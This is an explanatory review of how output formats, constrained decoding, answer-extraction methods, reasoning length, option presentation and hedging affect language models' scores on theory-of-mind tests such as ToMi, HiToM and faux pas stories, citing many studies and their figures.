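At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. Software called a mask sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. A permitted token with original probability *p* gets the new probability *p/Z*, where *Z* is the permitted tokens' total original probability.

Suppose that the tangerine question has the options A (envelope), B (box) and C (staircase), and that the format permits only a letter. The probabilities below are invented:

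| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Based | 0.90 | 0 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The probabilities of the three letters add up to 0.10, so the mask divides each by 0.10. At temperature zero the model then answers A, the envelope, which is wrong and had a probability of only 5% before masking. Without the mask, the model would have started with "Based", probably on the way to "Based on the story", and might have worked out that Elizabeth missed the move. First-token scoring would have picked the same answer as the mask does at temperature zero, and it has the same weakness.

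The remedy is a format that leaves the reasoning free and restricts only the end:

> Reasoning: [any text]
>
> Final answer: [A, B or C]

While the model is writing its reasoning, the mask permits any text, so "Based" keeps its probability of 0.90. After "Final answer:" the mask permits only the three letters. By then the reasoning is part of the model's input, and B might have a probability of 0.97 even without a mask. Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Balanced Curriculum Learning for Audio Question Answering*, used a pattern of this kind while training a model to answer questions about sounds. Accuracy rose only from 63.1% to 63.7%. They attributed the small gain to the model learning the format during training anyway.

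Other methods also keep the mask away from the reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the mask. If the trigger is the token that normally ends an output, the software makes the model state a choice where it would have stopped. A limit on the free part can also cut off a rambling output and get an answer from it, though the reasoning may be unfinished.

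Another option is to use two separate calls. *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that identify birds, flowers, cars and the like in photographs, choosing among 100 to nearly 1,500 names. The model first described what it saw, and a second call used constrained decoding to match that description to a name, without access to the photograph. Average accuracy for one model, Qwen-2.5VL-7B, was 39% with constrained decoding on the first reply, 49% with the second call added, and 56% when the instruction to give only a name was also dropped. The paper found that the remaining errors came more from descriptions with too little information to match than from the matching itself.

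A mask can guarantee a readable choice, provided that the output reaches the answer before the token cap. It cannot guarantee a grounded choice, meaning one that follows from the story. This output satisfies the format above perfectly:

> Reasoning: Mia will tell Elizabeth about the move.
>
> Final answer: A

A scoring program can read every answer a model gives even when almost all of them are wrong. In an experiment in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B had to join the last letters of eight names and write both its reasoning and its answer in JSON. Adding a mask that enforced the JSON format raised the share of outputs the program could read from 0% to 100%, but only 1.8% of the masked outputs were correct.

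### Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether format restrictions damage reasoning. That year, Tam and colleagues reported that they do, after comparing free text with JSON and similar formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Scores on math and letter puzzles usually fell, most of all under JSON mode. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes in choosing one.

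Kurt described problems with their comparison in *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for .txt, which sells constrained decoding software. The prompts differed between conditions, and one JSON-mode prompt told Llama-3-8B to use "the tool" but did not mention JSON, describe any tool or list the fields to fill in. Kurt wrote better prompts and reran three tasks on the same model. With the mask, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on grade-school math, from 73% to 77% on the last letters of four names, and from 41% to 44% on tracking objects as they change hands. The letter task has only 150 questions, so the gain there is about six answers, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Still, the reruns are good evidence against a large loss in accuracy. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) agrees that the original study had major flaws but maintains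 that structured output can hurt performance.

Part of the confusion was that requesting a format and enforcing it with a mask are separate things, and either could lower accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the two separately in *The Format Tax*, using math, science and logic questions on six open models. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

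In one exception, accuracy dropped by 59 points when a mask forced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano to answer math problems in XML, another structured format. The model wrote placeholders in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", instead of doing the calculation. Its predecessor did fine on the same prompt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

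In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues retested the mask by running ten open models on math and letter puzzles with and without it, using the same prompt for both runs of each model. Accuracy was never lower with the mask, and was sometimes much higher. When Gemma-2-9B had to reason in JSON, the mask raised its accuracy on grade-school math from 0% to 86.7%. But the zero is a poor measure of its math ability, because the scoring program could read only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it broke the requested format at all, even if the only fault was that the JSON sat inside code-block markers. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers, which probably explains why they found no benefit from the mask.

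The fairest test in the October study used two calls, with the masked and unmasked answers following from identical reasoning. On grade-school math, masking raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 88.8% to 90.1%. Gains were larger when the mask included information about the answer. In the task with four names, Llama-3-8B sometimes found the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters produced "oyaa". Combined with free reasoning, this kind of mask raised the model's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, whereas enforcing the format alone had no effect.

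Masking can help less on multiple-choice questions. A mask can rule out "E" or "garage", but it can't favor the box over the envelope, since both are on the list. The study's closest equivalent to a multiple-choice test is a small experiment in which four models labeled movie reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. Each step divides the probability of the right token by *Z*, which is never more than one. In the tangerine example, the probability of B rises from 0.03 to 0.30. But the proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed, so a mask that prevents the reasoning, as this one does, can still make a correct answer much less likely. Suppose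 that after "Based" the model would have reached B 80% of the time. Sampling without a mask, it would answer B with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.75. The mask cuts this to 0.30.

An elaborate format can do damage with no mask at all. Fan asked models to solve 100 hard math problems in JSON, with separate fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach and checking each step. Accuracy, in percent, was:

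| Model | Free reasoning | Same details requested in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Lee and colleagues had found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on math when answering in JSON, but their JSON had only two fields and their problems were easier on average. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to long outputs hitting the token cap. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when it was allowed four times as many tokens. Letting the models reason freely before filling in the JSON recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

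In Fan's most relevant task for social reasoning, the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps, much as it must track a tangerine in ToMi. JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on this task by 24 points, but changed the scores of Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-4o by only one point each.

It now looks settled that masking the final choice, after the model has finished reasoning, does little or no harm. A format can fairly clearly hurt when it displaces the reasoning or makes it much more laborious, especially in weaker models. How far this applies to the strongest models is less certain. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition math when it had to use JSON, but the difference was only seven answers out of 133. None of these studies used false-belief questions.

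### Reading the answer

Without a mask, a step called answer extraction has to turn the model's text into one of the options. A poor extraction method can change a score by more than a better prompt would.

Pattern matching searches the text for phrases such as "Answer: B" or "the correct answer is (B)". It costs almost nothing and always gives the same result on the same text. Molfese and colleagues tried 18 patterns in a fixed order and accepted the first match. None of the patterns fits "The most probable answer may be C", so a merely cautious phrasing can count as no answer. Patterns can also pick up the wrong letter. Take this invented output:

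> The first place to consider is A. But Elizabeth missed the move, so it must be B.

One of the 18 patterns is the word "is" followed by a letter, and none covers "must be", so the program would record A.

Kurt got very different scores from the same set of Llama-3-8B answers to the task with four names by changing only how he extracted them. A strict pattern gave 35%, the second model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "AAA R" because of the space. However, Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, and a higher score does not prove that an extraction method is more accurate.

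A second model can cope with more varied wording. It is given the question, the options and the output, and reports which option the output chose. Its accuracy depends heavily on how well it suits the task. Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 outputs by hand and found that their extraction script was right 95% of the time, against 66% for ChatGPT. But on survey answers, Wang and colleagues found that a Mistral model they had trained on 1,000 labeled answers was right 99% of the time, against 55% for simple string matching. Their training and test answers came from the same models, so the Mistral model might do worse on answers from other models.

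Molfese and colleagues compared both kinds of reader with people. The second models were two versions of xFinder, which its developers trained specifically to extract answers. The table gives agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Reader | No format requested | Reasoning, then tag | Tag only | Five solved examples |
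|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 74.7 | not possible | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Every automatic method that can extract answers from written reasoning performs worst on it, although people still agree almost perfectly on the answers. The extraction method can therefore change which prompt seems better. Averaged over the eight models on MMLU-Redux, pattern matching gave 57.6% for the prompt with reasoning and 57.7% for the prompt with only a tag, so reasoning didn't seem to help. With the larger xFinder, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%, so reasoning seemed to help by more than two points. For Mistral-7B, reasoning seemed to lower accuracy by 4.4 points under pattern matching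 but hardly at all under xFinder.

The answer rate explains the difference. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the outputs with reasoning, so the answer rate was 91.8% and accuracy among answered questions was 57.6/0.918, or about 63%. With only a tag, the answer rate was 99.4% and accuracy among answered questions was about 58%. Reasoning gave better answers but made more of them unreadable, and the two effects canceled out. (The benefit of reasoning was largest in science and math. On social science questions, xFinder found practically no difference between the two prompts. Those questions mostly test knowledge, though, and it is unclear whether questions about beliefs would behave the same way.)

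Using a second model to extract the answer can also make an output look better than it is. Molfese and colleagues took outputs with sound reasoning and changed the final answer to contradict it. Their human readers would mark such an output as having no valid answer, but the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them. Whether that is an error is debatable, since a test could reasonably count the last answer stated. xFinder also flagged only 10.9% of outputs that argued for several options in turn, which is harder to defend.

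In another test, they gave xFinder text that listed all the options and stated that one of them was correct and easy to identify, without naming it. There was no answer to extract, but the larger version still chose an option 59% of the time on MMLU-Redux, and was correct in 68% of those cases. Guessing among four options would have been right 25% of the time, so xFinder was evidently solving the questions itself. An extractor like this could mark a rambling output correct even if it never reached an answer.

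## How much reasoning to allow, and when to show the options

Outputs that ramble are often wrong, but it is hard to tell why. A model that keeps reasoning may abandon a correct answer. Hard questions may lead to both long outputs and mistakes. The output may also hit the token cap before it reaches an answer. Telling the model to reason less makes sense if the extra reasoning causes the errors, but if the cap causes them, raising it could work just as well.

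### Nine models with and without long reasoning

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. The two Qwen3 models count twice, because users can switch their reasoning on or off. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Long reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
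| o4-mini | Yes | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Yes | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench and worse in every pairing on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. R1 trailed V3 there by almost 15 points, mostly because of the deeply nested questions. R1 scored 19.6% on fourth-order questions, compared with 60.8% for V3.

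Gong and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned. OpenAI lets users set o3's "reasoning effort", which controls how much hidden reasoning it does before replying. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference.

For the open models, they capped the thinking directly. Once it passed a set number of tokens, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking, and the model had to answer. A cap of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it got with reasoning off. On ToMATO, the best cap raised Qwen3-32B only from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score with reasoning off. (The best cap differed by model and test, and they found it by trying several on the test questions themselves, so these scores are somewhat flattering.)

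Ordinary models gained from a step-by-step prompt. On HiToM, it raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both starting scores are lower than those in the table above, which would put the gains at about 3 and 6 points.

Gong and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of reasoning works best on complex social questions. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in math but has little to check when it guesses somebody's beliefs, so longer reasoning adds noise, confuses perspectives and replaces good first answers.

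They also suggest adapting the amount of reasoning to the question. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of HiToM's 240 fourth-order questions correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without. Always picking the right mode for each question would give 61% accuracy, compared with 45% for always using reasoning. But two runs in the same mode might also disagree on questions this hard, so some of that difference could be luck.

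### The output limit as a rival explanation

The experiments limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever the setting was adjustable. English text averages a little over four characters per token, so an output that hits this limit is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters long. R1's errors on HiToM peak in outputs of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues take this peak as a sign that long reasoning goes wrong, but it could also appear if the limit cut off many outputs mid-reasoning and the scoring program marked them wrong. This explanation is an inference, since their paper does not discuss it.

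Capping a model's reasoning makes it give an answer when it might otherwise have given none. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a cap of 2,000 tokens. If the 2,048-token limit applied to that model, the cap barely shortened its reasoning and mainly ensured that it answered.

The drop in o3's score could have the same cause, provided the limit counted its hidden reasoning. Suppose o3 finished every answer at the lowest effort, where it scored 83.8%, and was equally accurate on the answers it finished at the highest effort. Finishing only 82.7% of its answers at the highest effort would then explain the entire drop, since 0.827 × 83.8% = 69.3%. That would mean about one question in six went unfinished.

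R1's 19.6% on fourth-order questions is also suspiciously low. In a HiToM story that Gong and colleagues print, only three of the fifteen options are containers that the story mentions. A model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time. (Unfinished answers are not the only way to do worse than that. A model that always named the object's latest location might too.)

The limit probably does not explain everything. Gong and colleagues read incorrect outputs by hand and found real mistakes, such as assuming that Owen knew about a move that happened after he left. None of the five recurring types of error they list is an unfinished output. Reasoning models also lost in every pairing on ToMATO, where R1's errors were less concentrated in very long outputs.

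Counting how many outputs hit the limit at each effort level, then letting those outputs continue to the end, would settle most of this. If o3 still did worse at the highest effort with every answer complete, the extra reasoning would be the cause. If the gap closed, the cause would be the limit.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) ran a similar check on 1,276 hard math and exam problems, comparing Qwen3.5-9B with a version retrained to reason more briefly. With a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, about 16 times the HiToM limit, the original model reached the limit before finishing on 213 problems and the brief model on 93. Lorup forced an answer in those cases, and the brief model solved only 4 fewer problems overall. When both models could continue to 80,000 tokens, the brief model solved 25 fewer, so the lower limit had hidden most of the original model's advantage.

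A small test of other models found no harm from extra reasoning. In *OmniToM* (2026), models labeled characters' beliefs in 21 stories. GPT-5 was right 92.0% of the time at low effort and 92.5% at medium, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 93% with or without thinking. The test did not include high effort, where o3 did worst.

### Stopping at the third "wait"

Because no single cap suited every model and test, Gong and colleagues looked for a stopping signal in the reasoning itself. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck something or change approach. The method, Slow-to-Fast, works as follows:

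1. The model reasons as usual while software counts how often it writes "wait".
2. After two, the software watches for the point where a third is the likeliest next token.
3. It then inserts a preset sentence that pushes the model to answer by intuition.
4. The model continues from that sentence, and the count restarts.

They tried this on five open models with reasoning on, three of which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Accuracy before and after, in percent, was:

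| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 | 77.3 → 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 |

Four of the five models gained at least four points on HiToM. The method usually had little effect on the easier tests, and it lowered the Llama model's score on ToMBench by about three points.

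For Qwen3-8B on HiToM, a fixed cap of 1,500 tokens scored 70.6%, against 55.7% for counting "wait", possibly because a cap always ends the thinking, whereas a model can avoid the "wait" limit by writing "Alternatively" instead. That would again suggest that unfinished answers are the problem, although 1,500 tokens may just be a better place to stop. Slow-to-Fast also requires control over each token as the model writes it, so it works only on models that users run themselves.

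### Long and short answers to the same question

Comparing short outputs on some questions with long outputs on others mixes up length with difficulty. To avoid this, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They left out any answer whose reasoning was still unfinished at about 32,000 tokens, which also deals with the cut-off problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy in percent was:

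| Model | Shortest reasoning | Random choice | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The gaps were larger on competition math, where R1 scored 83.3% with its shortest reasoning and 58.9% with its longest. So longer reasoning goes with more errors even when the question is the same and the model finishes. This does not prove that length causes the errors, since a model that makes a mistake early may write more because its later steps don't work out. On the multiple-choice questions, R1's shortest answer was no better than one of its answers picked at random, so it seems more useful to distrust unusually long reasoning than to seek out the shortest.

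Lorup measured how much reasoning comes after the answer has settled. Every 2,048 tokens, a program closed the model's thinking, prompted it for a final answer and recorded the result. On the hard problems, 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking came after the last change in its recorded answer. That thinking is hard to cut safely because nobody knows at the time whether the answer will change again. Stopping as soon as three recorded answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

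Retraining worked better. A model retrained on its own shortest correct solutions used a third fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 problems and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%. The problems covered math, science, logic and coding, but nobody has shown that the result holds for belief questions.

### Asking the model to be concise

An instruction to be concise can shorten the final answer, the reasoning or both. Telling an ordinary model to give only a letter removes its written reasoning, but asking it to put its final answer in a tag does not affect the reasoning.

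Long final answers can be a sign of uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, on questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long. GPT-4 still gave longer replies about half the time. Some listed several answers or were vague, such as "It is very large" for a dataset with 3,029 items. On questions about research papers, wordy replies scored up to 28 points lower than short ones, even though the scoring method favored longer text. On all five datasets, models were also more uncertain when their replies were wordy, as measured by token probabilities for open models and by variation among repeated answers for closed ones.

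These models are now old, and the study left out multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open-ended ones. But if wordiness reflects doubt, telling a model to be brief may hide the doubt without improving the answer. Zhang and colleagues passed the question to a stronger model whenever the first reply was too long, rather than relying on stricter instructions.

Hakim's more recent experiment, reported in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), seems to show a large benefit from brevity. Hakim gave four larger models 115 questions on which small models had beaten large ones, using three prompts. The models averaged 40.2% with no restriction, 66.5% when told to be brief and 61.7% when told to give only the answer. On multiple-choice questions, "brief" meant a letter and one sentence of explanation.

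The 26-point gain is probably inflated. Hakim chose the questions because large models did badly on them with the unrestricted prompt, so almost any other prompt would have looked better. The unrestricted multiple-choice prompt also did not ask for a letter, unlike the other two, and the scoring program counted unreadable answers as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from more answers being readable. The reading-comprehension test, where the unrestricted prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", was the only one on which brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

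Comparing the two restricted prompts is more useful because both specified the form of the answer. Allowing a short explanation raised the score by about five points, which suggests that even these questions benefited from a little reasoning.

Brevity can also encourage hallucination. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, asked 17 models questions with false premises, many of them taken from satirical news. When asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one model answered Italy and invented a secret agreement to explain why. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting such premises, by up to 20%. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that correcting a false premise takes more words than going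 along with it.

This matters less on a social reasoning test, where the premise is normally sound and one of the options is correct. A model asked where Elizabeth will look for the tangerine has no false premise to correct, so a one-word answer leaves out nothing important. Brief reasoning is riskier, because the model may skip checking whether she saw it being moved.

A prompt is a fairly weak way to control the length of a reasoning model's output. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), telling models not to overthink cut their output by 22 to 24% on one set of questions and changed accuracy by less than half a point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes keep thinking even when told to answer directly. An effort setting or a token cap is more dependable, as long as the cap leaves room for the answer.

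Current models also still need to reason through questions about nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested several of them on 1,000 new questions with a direct prompt. GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of first-order questions right but only 36.0% of fifth-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 21.5%.

### Hiding the options until the end

Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often looked for reasons to support each option instead of working through the story. To test the effect of the options, they removed them from HiToM, where the answer is always the name of a container. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off.

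They conclude that options lead reasoning models to match when they should deduce, while ordinary models rely on the list for guidance. The output limit could also be involved. Without fifteen containers to discuss, a reasoning model may finish sooner and give more complete answers. Comparing output lengths with and without options would help show which explanation is right.

The second method, Think-to-Match, hides the options only while the model reasons about the story and question. When the model is about to write its third "wait" or end its thinking, the software inserts the options and an instruction to choose by intuition. This improved accuracy on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench.

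The difference is in the questions. "Where is the green pepper?" has one answer, and a model that has followed the story will find it on the list. But one ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile was a signal about going to the park. That was reasonable, but it matched none of the options, which were that Xiao Hong had seen something interesting, remembered a joke, thought it was fun to play after school, or wanted to suggest making new friends.

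For questions about motives or feelings, the prompt should include the options from the start, because they show what kind of explanation the question calls for. Withholding them makes sense when the story itself supplies a short list of possible answers, as in HiToM and ToMi.

### Removing wrong options

Another approach is to show the model fewer options. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exclusion of Thought* that wrong options distract models, and support this by removing some from existing tests. With two wrong options removed, Llama-3-8B's score on a multiple-choice version of grade-school math rose from 35.6% to 57.2%.

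However, removing options also makes guessing easier. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, and with two it is right 50% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share of questions it knows is:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Applying this formula to four of their tests gives, in percent:

| Test | Accuracy, all options | Accuracy, two removed | Known, all options | Known, two removed |
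|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 35.6 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 29.9 | 46.5 | 12.4 | 19.7 |
| School science (ARC) | 82.4 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 83.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.8 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

On grade-school math, easier guessing explains essentially all of the gain. On the other tests, a gain of about 4 to 7 points remains after accounting for guessing. The formula is crude because models do not guess evenly among the options, but it shows why the raw scores make wrong options look more harmful than they are.

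In real use, nobody can tell the model which options are wrong, so it has to eliminate them itself. Fu and colleagues' method gets a probability for each option and drops the least likely one. If the leading option is then far enough ahead of the runner-up, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the question is put to the model again with the shorter list. Fu and colleagues set the required lead using 5% of the questions in each dataset.

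On CommonsenseQA, the closest of their tests to social reasoning, this raised the accuracy of six small models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. But after more than two rounds of elimination on that test, the models became much more likely to throw out the correct answer. SimToM's filtering carries a similar risk.

Eliminating options helps little on a two-option ToMi question. HiToM has more options to eliminate, but most of them are easy. Twelve of the fifteen containers offered as answers never appear in the story about the green pepper, so a simple text search could rule them out. That would leave the three places where the pepper has been, and choosing among them still requires working out who saw which move.

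## Hedging, refusal and forced choice

A model can track who saw the tangerine move and still reply that the story doesn't make clear where Elizabeth thinks it is. Most tests score that reply the same as a wrong answer, so a low score may come from reluctance to commit rather than poor reasoning. Experimenters have tried to separate the two by rewording the question, requiring a definite answer or changing the penalty for abstaining.

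### Inconclusive answers about beliefs

*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) tested four OpenAI models on 16 short scenarios, each with a yes/no question about what somebody believes. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. When Sarah gets ready for a dance, does she assume the shoes are under her dress? The right answer is yes. The models replied in their own words, and each scenario ran 20 times, for a total of 320 replies per model and prompt.

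With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo got about half of the questions right, fewer than an older model, Davinci-2. Moghaddam and Honey attribute this mainly to inconclusive replies, in which the model often stated that there was too little information to tell. On yes/no questions, a score of 50% can result from guessing, or from answering half the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest.

Adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points, and adding two worked examples raised it by 25. Combining the prompt with the examples raised it by 41 points, to 91%. The same combination raised GPT-4's accuracy from just under 80% to 100%. People scored 87%, though they had only 18 seconds to read each scenario before the question appeared on a new screen.

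The worked examples could have helped in two ways. Both examples explain that somebody doesn't know about a change because they were away or asleep, which is close to stating the rule that characters know only what they witness. Both also end with "So, the answer is: No", which shows the model how to commit to an answer. Moghaddam and Honey report accuracy but not how often the models gave an answer, so readers can't tell how much the explanation and the answer format each contributed.

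The size of the 41-point gain also depends partly on how the graders distinguished a hedge from an answer. They marked a reply correct if it included the right reasoning as one possibility among several. One reply they marked correct called it unclear whether Sarah assumed her shoes were under her dress, and added that it depended on whether her sister had told her. Another reply, which they marked incorrect, retold the events and also called it unclear. Neither reply chose yes or no.

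### Asking which explanation is more likely

A faux pas is a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories such as one in which Lisa visits Jill's new house and says the curtains, which Jill has just bought, are horrible. The key question is whether the speaker knew, in this case whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and "no" is scored as correct in every story.

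GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. But only 2 of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew. In nearly all the errors, the model replied that the story did not give enough information.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might identify both possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might rank them correctly but not commit to an answer. The researchers then asked the models whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 improved greatly but still missed the faux pas on about 9% of items. For GPT-4, at least, the third explanation best fits these results.

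"Didn't know" was always the right answer, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score without understanding anything. Llama-2-70B, an open model that did poorly on most of the other tests, had outscored people on the original faux pas questions, scoring 100% in 14 of its 15 runs.

Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no clue either way. All versions asked which was more likely. The share of replies that were unsure, in percent, was:

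| Respondent | Suggests ignorance | No clue | Suggests knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 9.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 46.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's definite answers shifted in the right direction as the clues changed. Llama-2-70B gave definite answers more often, but they were much the same whether the remark suggested knowledge or gave no clue, so its earlier success probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance. GPT-4 gave unsure replies more often than people did in every version, but it did so most when the story gave no clue, which is when an unsure reply is most reasonable.

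### Prompting for a single answer

In pilot runs for *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues found that GPT models often gave inaccurate answers and listed several possibilities. To reduce hallucination and rambling, they instructed the models to be brief and precise, take the characters' perspective, and "give a single most likely answer". They collected their data in November 2023.

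GPT-4 earned 92% of the points on Holl-Etten and colleagues' faux pas test, compared with about 60% in the earlier study. The tests differed too much to attribute the higher score to the prompt. Holl-Etten and colleagues scored six questions per story, including easy ones such as who made the remark, while the 60% is for only the hard question about the speaker's knowledge. They also accepted correct answers that contained a "maybe", and probably used a newer version of GPT-4. They do not report a score without the special instructions, which would have been a more useful comparison.

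The separate count of uncertain wording is more informative. Even when asked for one answer, GPT-3.5 used words such as "maybe" in 30% of its English replies, and GPT-4 did so in 42% of its German ones. A model can choose one answer and still sound unsure of it. A multiple-choice test needs only the choice, so a prompt may have worked even if some hedging remains in the reasoning.

A more forceful prompt can remove the wording too. In an experiment posted on LessWrong, *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), three small models answered 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question appeared alone, with an invitation to share caveats, or with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in all 900 replies from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment). The averages were:

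| Type of question | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On opinion questions, the large drop from 1.59 to 0.43 is a fairer measure than the headline drop from 2.38 to 0.43, because the 2.38 comes from a prompt that asked for caveats.

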